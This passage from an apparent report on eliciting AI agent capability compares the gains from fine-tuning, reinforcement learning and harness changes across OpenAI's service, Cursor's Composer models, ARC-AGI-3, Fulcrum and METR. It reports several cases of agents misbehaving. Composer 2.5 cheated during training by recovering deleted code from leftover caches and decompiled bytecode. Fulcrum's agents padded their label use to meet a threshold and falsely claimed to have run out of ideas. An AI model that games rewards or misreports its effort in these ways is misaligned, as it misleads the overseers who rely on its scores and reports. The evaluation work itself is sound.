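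Most of the tasks are private, so nobody else can rerun them with a better prompt or a different grader. Customers also measured some of the gains with the same score they had used as the reward. Cognition's reward counted only the files a user had edited, although a different set of files might have fixed the same problem. Training could therefore have taught the agent its users' habits as well as better judgement about code. Ambience's task has a similar problem, because human experts sometimes disagree about the right billing code.

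Hang attributed much of the benefit to unfamiliar settings. He said the agent will "work well out of the box" if the customer's tools behave like the ones OpenAI uses for in-house training, such as Codex's shell commands. With other tools, the model may make too many calls or supply the wrong inputs, which Agent RFT corrects. His account fits the hypothesis that in-house training leaves little to gain where a customer's setup resembles the developer's. Cognition's result fits less well, because its agent used ordinary shell commands and file reads and still gained 10 points.

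A gain from adapting to one company's tools is little evidence that GPT-5 could learn to do harder work in general. Gu and colleagues showed how to separate tool-specific gains from general ones in small open models, by renaming the tools and measuring how much of the gain remained. Qodo or Cosine could run the same test on their tuned versions of GPT-5, but outsiders have no access to those versions.

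These reasons all suggest that the reported gains overstate the improvement that fine-tuning generally provides, but the service's limits bias the gains downward. Customers could not choose the training algorithm, and most of those whose data sizes are known used between 100 and 1,000 examples. Surge AI's researchers and Chroma trained open models on more tasks than that. A better-resourced team with GPT-5's weights could have gained more than any of OpenAI's customers did. The published figures don't show which bias is larger.

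### The closing of the service

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers it would wind down its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access first. On 2 July, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to start new training jobs. The remaining customers will lose that ability on 6 January 2027. Customers can keep using their existing tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

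The public version of RFT works only on o4-mini, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its tuned versions. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed it will add no new models to the platform. Public RFT would therefore run out of models more than two months before the final deadline. SFT is available on GPT-4.1 nano, which also shuts down on 23 October 2026, and on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI will retire on 14 January 2027. GPT-5 and its tuned versions shut down on 11 December 2026. After these shutdowns, even Qodo, Cosine and Mako will be unable to repeat their measurements unless they arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI.

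OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, saying that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats", that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that fewer customers need fine-tuning. Better instruction following would remove many of the failures that ARC Evals called spurious, which gives some support to the hypothesis of shrinking gains. But the email is evidence about demand, which can fall while training still improves results. A company that gets an acceptable result from a prompt has no reason to pay for training, even if training would have added another 10 points. Some developers suspected other motives. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one guessed, without offering evidence, that OpenAI was short of computing power.

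Sawers, who writes for Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, also quotes Laurie Voss of the software company Arize. Voss thinks a few companies, such as Cursor and Cognition, now train models more than ever, with their own specialists and computers, while most others have stopped training and work on the harness instead. If he is right, the service closed because it suited neither group, and the companies best placed to judge still consider further agent training worthwhile.

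### What outsiders can still obtain

Some closed models can still be fine-tuned through managed services. In May 2026, Sawers listed Google's Gemini models on Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, without naming versions. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, kept offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after OpenAI stopped, but accepted new customers only until 31 March 2026. Microsoft's guide, also titled *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, lists RFT as generally available for o4-mini and in private preview for GPT-5. Its service pauses a job when the cost reaches $5,000, but the customer can choose to continue.

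The OpenAI models available for fine-tuning are all old. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 models as replacements, but its fine-tuning guides don't list any of them as available for training.

OpenAI's timetable includes no exception for safety evaluators or government testing institutes. An institute could still negotiate access privately. OpenAI gave METR its "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could in principle run a training job on an institute's tasks. But the institute would need OpenAI's agreement each time, and testing a model with its refusals removed does not show what it could learn from further training.

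The loss also affects evaluators who test models in their own harnesses. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026), a blog post, argues that large developers increasingly train their models to work in the developers' own harnesses, and that outsiders can no longer use fine-tuning to undo this. Its example is the programmer Mario Zechner, who struggled to make GPT and Claude models behave as he wanted in Pi, an open-source harness. Models don't always do worse in an outside harness. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seemed to do better in METR's harness than in OpenAI's. But when a model does do worse, the evaluator's score will be too low, and the evaluator can no longer use fine-tuning, the most direct way to correct it.

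The service could have supported a good test of whether gains from tuning shrink over time. When an audience member asked Zi and Hang what happens to a tuned model when OpenAI releases a better one, Hang replied that the customer can keep the same tools and grader, select the new model and train again. An evaluator could have done this with one set of tasks on o4-mini, then GPT-5, then a GPT-6 model, and compared the gains. Outsiders cannot finish that series without training access to the newest models. The gain from tuning those models might be small or large, and an untuned score alone gives no grounds for treating it as zero.

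## A large outside training budget spent on an open model: Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

OpenAI's customers could only train within the limits of its service, but an outsider can spend as much as it can afford on training an open model. Cursor, which sells a programming tool with a built-in coding agent, trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and released the result as Composer 2 in March 2026. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training. In Cursor's harness, Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3% on Terminal-Bench and Composer 2 scored 61.7%. Composer 2.5, which Cursor trained from the same starting weights and released in May, scored 69.3%. The 22-point gain from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2.5 looks like strong evidence against the hypothesis of shrinking gains, especially for a model this large, provided that the starting weights already included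 Moonshot's own agent training.

### Which weights Cursor started from

A developer can publish a model's weights before or after post-training. If Cursor had started from pretrained weights, it would have replaced Moonshot's agent training with its own. Comparing the scores of Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 would then show which company had trained the same pretrained model better, but not how much Cursor's training could add to Moonshot's.

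Cursor's researchers call Kimi K2.5 their "base model", a term that normally means pretrained weights, but they don't say which stage of its training they started from. They almost certainly used the post-trained weights, because Moonshot seems to have published no others. Moonshot announced the release of the post-trained checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Its *Kimi K2.5* collection on Hugging Face contains only that model, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) entry records that no base weights could be found. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that both Composer models started from the same "open-source checkpoint", which makes a private copy of the pretrained weights unlikely. Cursor's researchers also use "base model" for the finished Kimi K2.5 agent when they compare its benchmark scores with Composer 2's.

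Moonshot had already trained Kimi K2.5 extensively as an agent before Cursor added its own training. Moonshot used SFT on trajectories from its earlier models and in-house specialists to teach precise tool calls, then applied RL to reasoning, coding and agent tasks. It also trained the model to divide large jobs among copies of itself that work in parallel.

However, some of Moonshot's post-training may not have survived. Cursor began by training the model on a large amount of code, which can weaken habits learned in post-training. Cursor also seems to have cared little about those habits when it chose a starting model. Its researchers compared Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 on their knowledge of software libraries, their ability to track a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. They deliberately ignored agent benchmarks because they had found that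 RL can change a model's agent skills drastically.

Cursor did not publish a score for the model after the code training and before the RL, so outsiders can't tell how much of Moonshot's agent training the code training erased and the RL had to restore. The net improvement over Kimi K2.5 still counts as a residual gain, since anyone can download the released weights and could train them the same way.

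### Continued pretraining, then agentic RL

In the phase Cursor calls "continued pretraining", the model learned to predict the next token in a large collection of text, mostly code. Cursor used most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then trained on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and finished with a short round of SFT on coding tasks. The model's error in predicting Cursor's private code fell steadily throughout this phase.

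For the agentic RL, Cursor ran the model in the same harness its customers use, with tools to read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the codebase and the web. The model made several attempts at each task, and Cursor rewarded each attempt based on whether the code was correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice. Training then made the better attempts at each task more probable, as in DeepSeek's policy gradient method. Cursor used each task only once and updated all of the model's roughly one trillion weights, whereas Surge AI's researchers trained only a small adapter in their Kimi experiment.

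Some RL methods divide each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Cursor left this division out of the usual formula, a change that matters most for a model that already solves many of its training tasks. Suppose all eight attempts at a task succeed, but four earn 1.00 and four earn 0.98 because they were slightly wordier. The advantages are +0.01 and −0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the division would turn them into +1 and −1. A group with four successes and four failures would give the same values, so the model would learn as much from a trivial difference in length as from the difference between success and failure.

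The reward also includes a penalty for effort, C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)), where x combines an attempt's tokens, tool calls and turns into one number, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 2 for an effort of 3 and 6 for an effort of 15, so five times the effort only triples the penalty. The model learns to be quick on easy tasks but can still persist on hard ones. An evaluator who wanted the highest score would have no reason to apply such a penalty, so Composer 2 may be weaker than the best agent Cursor could have trained for the same money.

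When a long task produces more text than the model can take in at once, Composer 2 summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. Every token in the chain, including those in the summaries, receives the final reward, so RL reinforces summaries that help the model succeed and discourages those that lose something important. Cursor found that self-summarizing consistently caused fewer errors than compressing the text with a separate prompt, and used far fewer tokens.

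Training at this scale also needs specialised engineering. Like DeepSeek, Cursor had to send each token through the same sub-networks when generating attempts and when training on them. How the graphics processors rounded numbers also mattered. Training broke down after about a hundred steps when Cursor used a faster, approximate form of division in one low-precision number format.

### How much the scores rose

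Cursor tested Kimi K2.5 in its own harness and also listed Moonshot's published scores. The table shows both sets of scores, along with those of the two Composer models in Cursor's harness. SWE-bench Multilingual consists of software repair tasks in several programming languages. The Composer 2.5 scores come from Cursor's product page *介绍 Composer 2.5*, which is partly in Chinese.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's test (%) | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's harness (%) | Composer 2 (%) | Composer 2.5 (%) |
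|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.8 | 47.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0 | 65.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| CursorBench, March 2026 version | – | 36.0 | 61.3 | – |
| CursorBench 3.1, harder tasks | – | – | 52.2 | 63.2 |

The size of the gain depends on which Kimi K2.5 score is the starting point.

| Comparison | Terminal-Bench gain in points | Share of failures removed | SWE-bench Multilingual gain in points | Share of failures removed |
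|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | 14.4 | 27% | 8.6 | 25% |
| Composer 2 and Moonshot's own score | 10.9 | 22% | 0.7 | 3% |
| Composer 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | 22.0 | 42% | 14.7 | 42% |
| Composer 2.5 and Moonshot's own score | 18.5 | 38% | 6.8 | 25% |

Comparing the models in one harness shows how much the training helped Cursor's customers. But an evaluator who wants to know the most that Kimi K2.5 can do would run it, without further training, in the harness that suits it best. Moonshot's scores are a better starting point for that, and Composer 2's gain on SWE-bench Multilingual almost disappears when measured against them. The test settings also differed, and Cursor's may have held Kimi K2.5 back on that benchmark, because Cursor added only a short request to solve the issue and gave no instructions about writing or running tests.

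Cursor ran the Composer tests itself and published the scores without margins of error. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports an independent test of Composer 2.5 by the company Artificial Analysis. Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an index of coding-agent benchmarks, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's harness and 65 for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, both at high reasoning settings. These scores show that Composer 2.5 is a strong agent, but not how much it improved on Kimi K2.5.

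### What Cursor changed for Composer 2.5

During RL, the model eventually solved most of its training tasks, which left it little to learn from them. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore selected and created harder tasks as training went on, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. For one kind of synthetic task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase while keeping the rest functional. The model being trained then has to rebuild the feature, and the original tests check the result.

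Cursor also gave the model feedback on individual steps. An attempt may contain hundreds of tool calls, so a single call to a tool that doesn't exist has almost no effect on the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of such a mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next tokens. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. Cursor also used this method for coding style and communication. For the continued pretraining, it used Muon as the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes.

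Cursor hasn't reported how much each change contributed, but both Composer models started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, so the difference between them comes from Cursor's own work. Within two months of Composer 2, Composer 2.5 scored 7.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench, up from 61.7%, and 6.1 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. It removed about a fifth of Composer 2's remaining failures on each benchmark, so Composer 2 hadn't reached the limit of what Kimi K2.5 could learn.

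The harder synthetic tasks also gave the model new ways to cheat. In one case, it found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out the format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents. This cheating inflates the training reward and could inflate a benchmark score if the test environments contain similar leftovers.

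Composer 2.5 may be the last model that Cursor builds on Kimi K2.5. In The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, a Cursor co-founder described a successor that is not built on an open model and uses 10 to 20 times the compute of earlier Cursor models. Cursor was training it with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, which has since bought Cursor. On 8 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* that the companies planned to release their joint model as early as that day. Because they trained it from scratch, its scores don't measure how much outsiders can add to a finished model.

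### Whether RL taught the model new solutions

Mehta and colleagues cited the view that RL mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. One way to test this is to compare the model's average success rate per attempt with its best-of-K rate, the share of tasks it solves at least once in K attempts.

For example, suppose a model faces 100 tasks. It solves 40 of them half the time and never solves the other 60. Its average is 20%, and its best-of-8 score is about 40%. If RL raises the success rate on those 40 tasks to 90% and changes nothing else, the average rises to 36% but best-of-8 stays at about 40%. If RL instead teaches the model to solve 15 new tasks half the time, the average rises only to 27.5%, but best-of-8 rises to about 55%.

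During Composer 2's RL, both scores rose on a set that combined tasks held out from training with tasks from CursorBench. Cursor's researchers conclude that RL did more than reweight solutions the model could already produce. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush suggests that the model was "learning new solution paths".

That interpretation is plausible, but a rise in best-of-K can't prove it. If the model solves a task in 1% of its attempts, it has about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight. If RL raises the rate to 20%, that chance becomes 83%, even though the model could already find the solution. Ruling this out would require a very large number of attempts with the pre-RL model. The comparison also starts after continued pretraining, so part of the rise may come from the model learning to use knowledge it gained in that phase.

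This matters to evaluators because looking for latent capability with repeated attempts costs less than doing so with RL. OpenAI used repeated attempts with gpt-oss to estimate how many tries the model would need to solve most of the security challenges. If RL only made known solutions more frequent, an evaluator could run the untuned model many times and find nearly all the tasks that RL would make it solve reliably. Cursor's result suggests that, with a practical number of attempts, the evaluator would miss some tasks that a well-trained version could solve.

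### A budget larger than the original training run

Cursor's announcement of Composer 2 did not mention Kimi K2.5, but users worked out the connection. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then confirmed it and said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base (quoted in The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026). By this account, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the developer of Kimi K2.5 had used to train it. Sanger (2026), a Cursor co-founder, described the continued pretraining and RL as "a 4x scale-up", which may refer to the same ratio of total to base compute. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share of the compute at 85%, or almost six times the base.

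Cursor's share of the training for Composer 2 was about 300 times what Davidson and colleagues took as the usual upper end for fine-tuning, so its work resembles a full training programme by a second developer.

By a rough calculation, Cursor's share of the compute cost about $24 million. Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens, then trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion more. Each token passes through about 32 billion active parameters, and training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Excluding Moonshot's post-training, the total is 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²), or about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Cursor's share is three times this, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. If one GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that takes about 12 million GPU-hours, priced here at $2 each.

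| Training | Approximate GPU-hours | Approximate cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Raoof and colleagues' RL run on Qwen3-8B | 1,100 | $2,200 |
| OpenAI's assumed attacker for gpt-oss | 2.1 million | $4 million |
| Cursor's training of Composer 2 | 12 million | $24 million |
| Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 | 23 million | $45 million |

The Cursor figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. For example, both would be half as large if Robinson counted only the second 15 trillion tokens as the base. Even at half the estimate, Composer 2 would have taken about three times the budget that OpenAI assumed for a well-funded attacker, and thousands of times the compute of the academic run. Few safety evaluators could afford a training run of that size.

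More training helped Cursor. Composer 2.5 used more compute than Composer 2 and scored higher, although Cursor also changed its methods. A much smaller project might still have achieved part of Cursor's gain on Terminal-Bench. With only 1,700 tasks, Surge AI's researchers gained about as many points on that benchmark as Composer 2 did, but they used a newer Kimi model and a newer version of the test. Cursor also wanted a product that was fast, cheap and pleasant to work with, so benchmark scores measure only part of what it paid for.

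### Knowledge, practice and fit to the harness

Cursor's gains could come from new knowledge of code, more practice as an agent, or familiarity with Cursor's harness. The published results only partly separate these causes.

The best evidence on the role of knowledge is an experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a much smaller coding model that Fang and colleagues also trained. Cursor's researchers gave copies of it three different amounts of continued pretraining, then put every copy through the same short SFT and RL run. The copies that predicted text better before RL earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps, so continued pretraining seems to make later RL more productive. But the experiment measured training reward on a small model, so we can't tell from it how many of Composer 2's 14 points on Terminal-Bench came from knowledge.

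The best-of-K results show that agent practice contributed too, because both scores rose during RL. Cursor trained and tested the model in its own harness, and only some of that improvement would carry over to others.

Comparing Kimi K2.5's scores in Cursor's harness with those from Moonshot's own tests gives a rough idea of how much fit to the harness could matter. In Cursor's harness, the model scored 3.5 points lower on Terminal-Bench and 7.9 points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual. If an unfamiliar harness caused all of this difference and Cursor's training removed it, better fit would account for about a quarter of Composer 2's gain on Terminal-Bench and more than nine-tenths of its gain on SWE-bench Multilingual. For Composer 2.5, the shares would be about a sixth on Terminal-Bench and about half on SWE-bench Multilingual. Differences in prompts and settings make these estimates uncertain.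 Outside models also don't always score lower in Cursor's harness. GLM-5 scored 6.4 points lower there than its developer reported on SWE-bench Multilingual, but 3.4 points higher on Terminal-Bench.

The largest gain, 25.3 points, was on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. The requests are short, with a median of 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual. Cursor designed its RL tasks to resemble real sessions in its product, so the training was unusually similar to the test. GPT-5.4 scored 63.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 58.2% on the same tasks, though Cursor had trained neither, so an unfamiliar harness can't be the whole reason for Kimi K2.5's low score of 36.0%.

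The Artificial Analysis results also suggest that Composer 2.5 gets some advantage from its fit with Cursor's harness. It scored below Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 when those models ran at high reasoning settings in their own developers' harnesses, but above them when they ran in Cursor's command-line tool. Running Composer 2.5 in a harness it had never used, or renaming its tools as Gu and colleagues did, would test this directly. Cursor is much better placed than outsiders to run these tests because it sells the model through its own software.

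## Gains from changing the harness instead of the model

Cursor kept its harness fixed and changed the weights, while other groups have run one set of weights in different harnesses. A better harness and further training can fix the same failures. If an agent stops too early, for example, an outsider can train it to persist or write a harness that makes it continue. The gain from fine-tuning therefore depends partly on which failures the harness already fixes.

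### GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a solution. People can solve every game. The score compares the model's moves with those of human testers, so it measures efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's newest model in two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

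The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. Astra used its notes well, recording positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises older parts of a long conversation (called compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Cost | Provider Adapter (%) | Cost | Difference in points |
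|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | $38,166 | 98.0 | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | $49,791 | 96.7 | $23,457 | 61.5 |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, there is little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain at that setting presumably came from the fuller record of earlier moves. The Standard scores also look noisy, since low reasoning effort did worse than none. ARC Prize's policy is to report a single run, not an average.

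Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticized the benchmark's official harness, based on a test of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI says it trains its models with both features, so the official harness tested Sol under conditions unlike its in-house training.

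ARC Prize still uses the Standard score to compare companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the context tools its developer designed for it, and ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixed the two harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

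Harnesses built for the benchmark itself are a separate problem. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness contained its builders' solution to the known game, so the 97.1% is weak evidence of the model's own ability. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects this kind of harness but accepts general settings that any customer can use, despite "a potential parity issue" between providers, if the settings and costs are clear.

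The 99.9% score is the better measure of what Astra can do, since any customer can switch these features on. If OpenAI let an outsider fine-tune Astra on similar games, training could add up to 37 points in the Standard harness, perhaps by teaching the model to keep fuller notes. It could add at most 0.1 points in the Provider Adapter, where the score is already 99.9%.

### Getting an agent to keep trying

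The ARC-AGI-3 result came from restoring information that the harness had discarded. Fulcrum's *Agents are under-elicited*, published in June 2026, describes gains from changing how long and how carefully an agent works. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, writes a prompt that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses to produce poems. A second copy of Opus 4.6 scores the poems according to hidden preferences that the agent has to discover. Each score uses up one label from a fixed budget of 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and the agent may submit its final prompt at any time.

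Fulcrum splits performance into efficiency, the improvement an agent gets from each label, and propensity, the amount of the budget it uses before it stops. Given a budget of 10,000 labels, the ordinary agent stopped after about 2,600 on average and scored 0.47. With a better prompt and a harness that handed the work to a fresh agent at every submission, it used about 9,800 labels and scored 0.85. Scores also roughly doubled at the smaller budgets.

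The prompt mostly improved efficiency. Agents with the full prompt used no more labels than before, but they wrote about 1.3 times as many tokens per run at the largest budget. The most useful part of the prompt told the agent that the judge's preferences were learnable and that a nearly perfect solution existed. On its own, the sentence about learnability raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 with 1,000 labels. Some of that gain may not carry over to real work, because a researcher with an open problem can't truthfully tell the agent that a solution exists.

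Propensity was harder to change. When Fulcrum rejected submissions until the agent had used 95% of its labels, the agents rescored old prompts in huge batches to reach the threshold. Another version of the harness answered every submission with an instruction to work harder. In 13 of 15 such runs with the largest budget, the agent eventually claimed to have run out of ideas, with more than half the labels left on average.

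The handoff worked better. When the agent submitted, the harness ended its session and gave its files and a summary to a new copy, which continued with an empty context. Compacting the conversation every 40,000 tokens had a similar effect. These methods helped even with a budget of 1,000 labels, which agents nearly exhausted without them. At that budget, agents using these methods spent about 2.4 times as many tokens on the same number of labels, so they were thinking more about each result.

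Wallace and colleagues saw the same failures in gpt-oss, which abandoned promising approaches too soon, and Mehta and colleagues reduced them in Kimi K2.7 Code with RL. Fulcrum's agents became much more persistent even though Fulcrum did not fine-tune them. How much training would add after the handoffs is unknown, and all the tasks were versions of the same poem problem.

### METR's null result

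METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no gain from using commercial coding harnesses, even though Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into theirs than an evaluator can. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, METR's own harness, where one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals.

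METR compared time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, across harnesses and resampled its data to judge the uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Triframe may be better, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had also shown no major improvement from Claude Code.

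Some transcripts suggest why. Developers built Claude Code and Codex for a person who checks in on the work, but nobody checks in during METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted it. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once finished a four-step plan, realised that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of a task that limited the number of queries, it wasted most of them with a script that didn't print the answers.

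The comparison could have missed a moderate difference. METR (2026) had estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The harness comparison should be more precise because it ran both harnesses on the same newer set of tasks, but METR concluded only that the difference is probably not huge. METR also seems to have compared each commercial harness with the better of METR's own two for that model, since preliminary tests had favoured ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. And it ran GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI tuned for its coding harness. METR thought GPT-5-Codex might do much better in Codex but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. A larger token budget probably would not have changed the result much, since giving Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens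 barely changed the preliminary result.

ReAct is crude, but it shows the model the results of its earlier actions, which is most of what an agent needs for software tasks. The difference from ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a harness matters most when it leaves out something the model needs, and that extra sophistication matters less once the basic loop works. GPT-5 may have more to gain from training than from a new harness. The Codex harness did not help it in METR's tests, while Qodo's fine-tuning did, although on a different kind of task.

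### When to stop changing the harness

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared both methods on the same models and tasks in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*. They used DeepPlanning, a benchmark in which an agent plans a multi-day trip with tools for flights, hotels and distances. A program scores the final plan between 0 and 1. They used 48 tasks for development and kept another 72 for the final tests.

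Tian and colleagues decide whether to change the harness or train the model by looking at how the agent fails. Software checks each low-scoring attempt for warning signs, such as repeating one tool call three times, using up the allowed steps, or being blocked by the harness. They call these process failures and expect a better harness to remove them. If the agent delivers a poor plan with none of these signs, they call it a content failure and expect that only training will help. By this rule, an evaluator should stop working on the harness once the agent nearly always delivers a plan and poor plans are the largest group of failures.

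In each round, Kimi K3 read the records of failed runs and proposed two edits to the harness's prompts, tools or rules. An edit was kept only if it passed a fixed set of checks. The new harness was then tested again so that a lucky score would not become the standard for the next round. The harness for Qwen3.5-4B went through 13 rounds, and the one for Qwen3.5-9B went through five.

The smaller model delivered a plan in 59% of attempts at the start and 88% at the end, and the share of attempts that looped or ran out of budget fell from 64% to 37%. Poor plans rose from 10% to 28% because many attempts that used to get stuck now ended in a poor plan. The larger model already delivered a plan in 97% of attempts. Its loops fell from 39% to 17%, but poor plans stayed at about a quarter of attempts and became the most common failure. Its last four proposed edits all scored below the harness they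 were meant to improve.

This ceiling may come from the procedure more than from harnesses in general. The procedure gave Kimi K3 counts of each failure type but no summary of which requirements the poor plans had broken. But when Tian and colleagues added that summary and ran the procedure on Gemma 4 12B, the gain was still within the noise.

They then trained a LoRA adapter for each Qwen model on that model's best attempts in the improved harness, using 82 attempts for the smaller model and 98 for the larger. The table gives scores on the 72 held-out tasks for the adapter that did better on the development tasks.

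| Model | Starting harness, untuned | Improved harness, untuned | Starting harness, tuned | Improved harness, tuned | Gain from tuning in starting harness | Gain from tuning in improved harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.164 | 0.297 | 0.290 | 0.379 | 0.126 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.323 | 0.442 | 0.454 | 0.449 | 0.131 | 0.007 |

Combining tuning with harness edits helped the 4B model more than either did alone, but once the 9B model had one, adding the other made no measurable difference. Tuning did change how the 9B model failed. In the starting harness, it reduced poor plans from 28% of attempts to 5%, which the harness edits had not done.

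Size alone did not predict how much a model gained from a better harness. Three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters gained nothing, and the plans they delivered at the start scored only 0.13 to 0.17. Tencent's hy3, which started at 0.69, gained 0.065. Delivering more plans doesn't help much if the plans are bad. There is less support for the other half of the rule, which is to train a model that fails mostly through poor plans. Gemma 4 12B fit that description and delivered a plan in 98% of attempts, but neither of the two training methods produced a clear gain on the held-out tasks.

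### The placebo and the noise

To check that the gain came from the content of the attempts and not from fine-tuning itself, Tian and colleagues trained a placebo adapter for the 9B model on the same prompts, each paired with another prompt's answer. On the held-out tasks, the untuned model scored 0.379, the real adapter 0.426 and the placebo 0.152. Agents with the placebo took 52 to 65 turns per attempt, compared with 19 for the untuned model.

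The placebo shows that the match between situation and action matters. But it is a harsh control, because training on mismatched answers teaches the model to act wrongly. It can't show how much of the real adapter's gain came from better planning rather than from learning the format of a good plan. Training on the model's unselected attempts would have been a gentler test.

These gains were also unstable in the same experiment. The real adapter added 0.047 on the held-out tasks that night, about a third of the 0.131 in the main comparison, mainly because the untuned model did better. Tian and colleagues treat differences below 0.035 as noise and found that one configuration could drift by up to 0.05 between nights. The untuned scores in the improved harness were recorded two nights before the rest of the table. The development tasks, which also supplied the training data, were all run on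 one night. On these tasks, tuning again added less in the improved harness than in the starting one: 0.041 compared with 0.151 for the 4B model, and 0.010 compared with 0.050 for the 9B model.

### Gains that training cannot replace

Tian and colleagues repeated the procedure with the 9B model on WebArena-Lite, a test of web browsing. The improved harness raised the score on 117 unseen tasks from 0.256 to 0.344. Most of the gain during development came from one edit, which kept the last two web pages in the model's context instead of one. Adapters trained on the successful attempts did not raise the score in either harness. In the starting harness, the tuned models scored 0.216 and 0.231, slightly below the untuned model.

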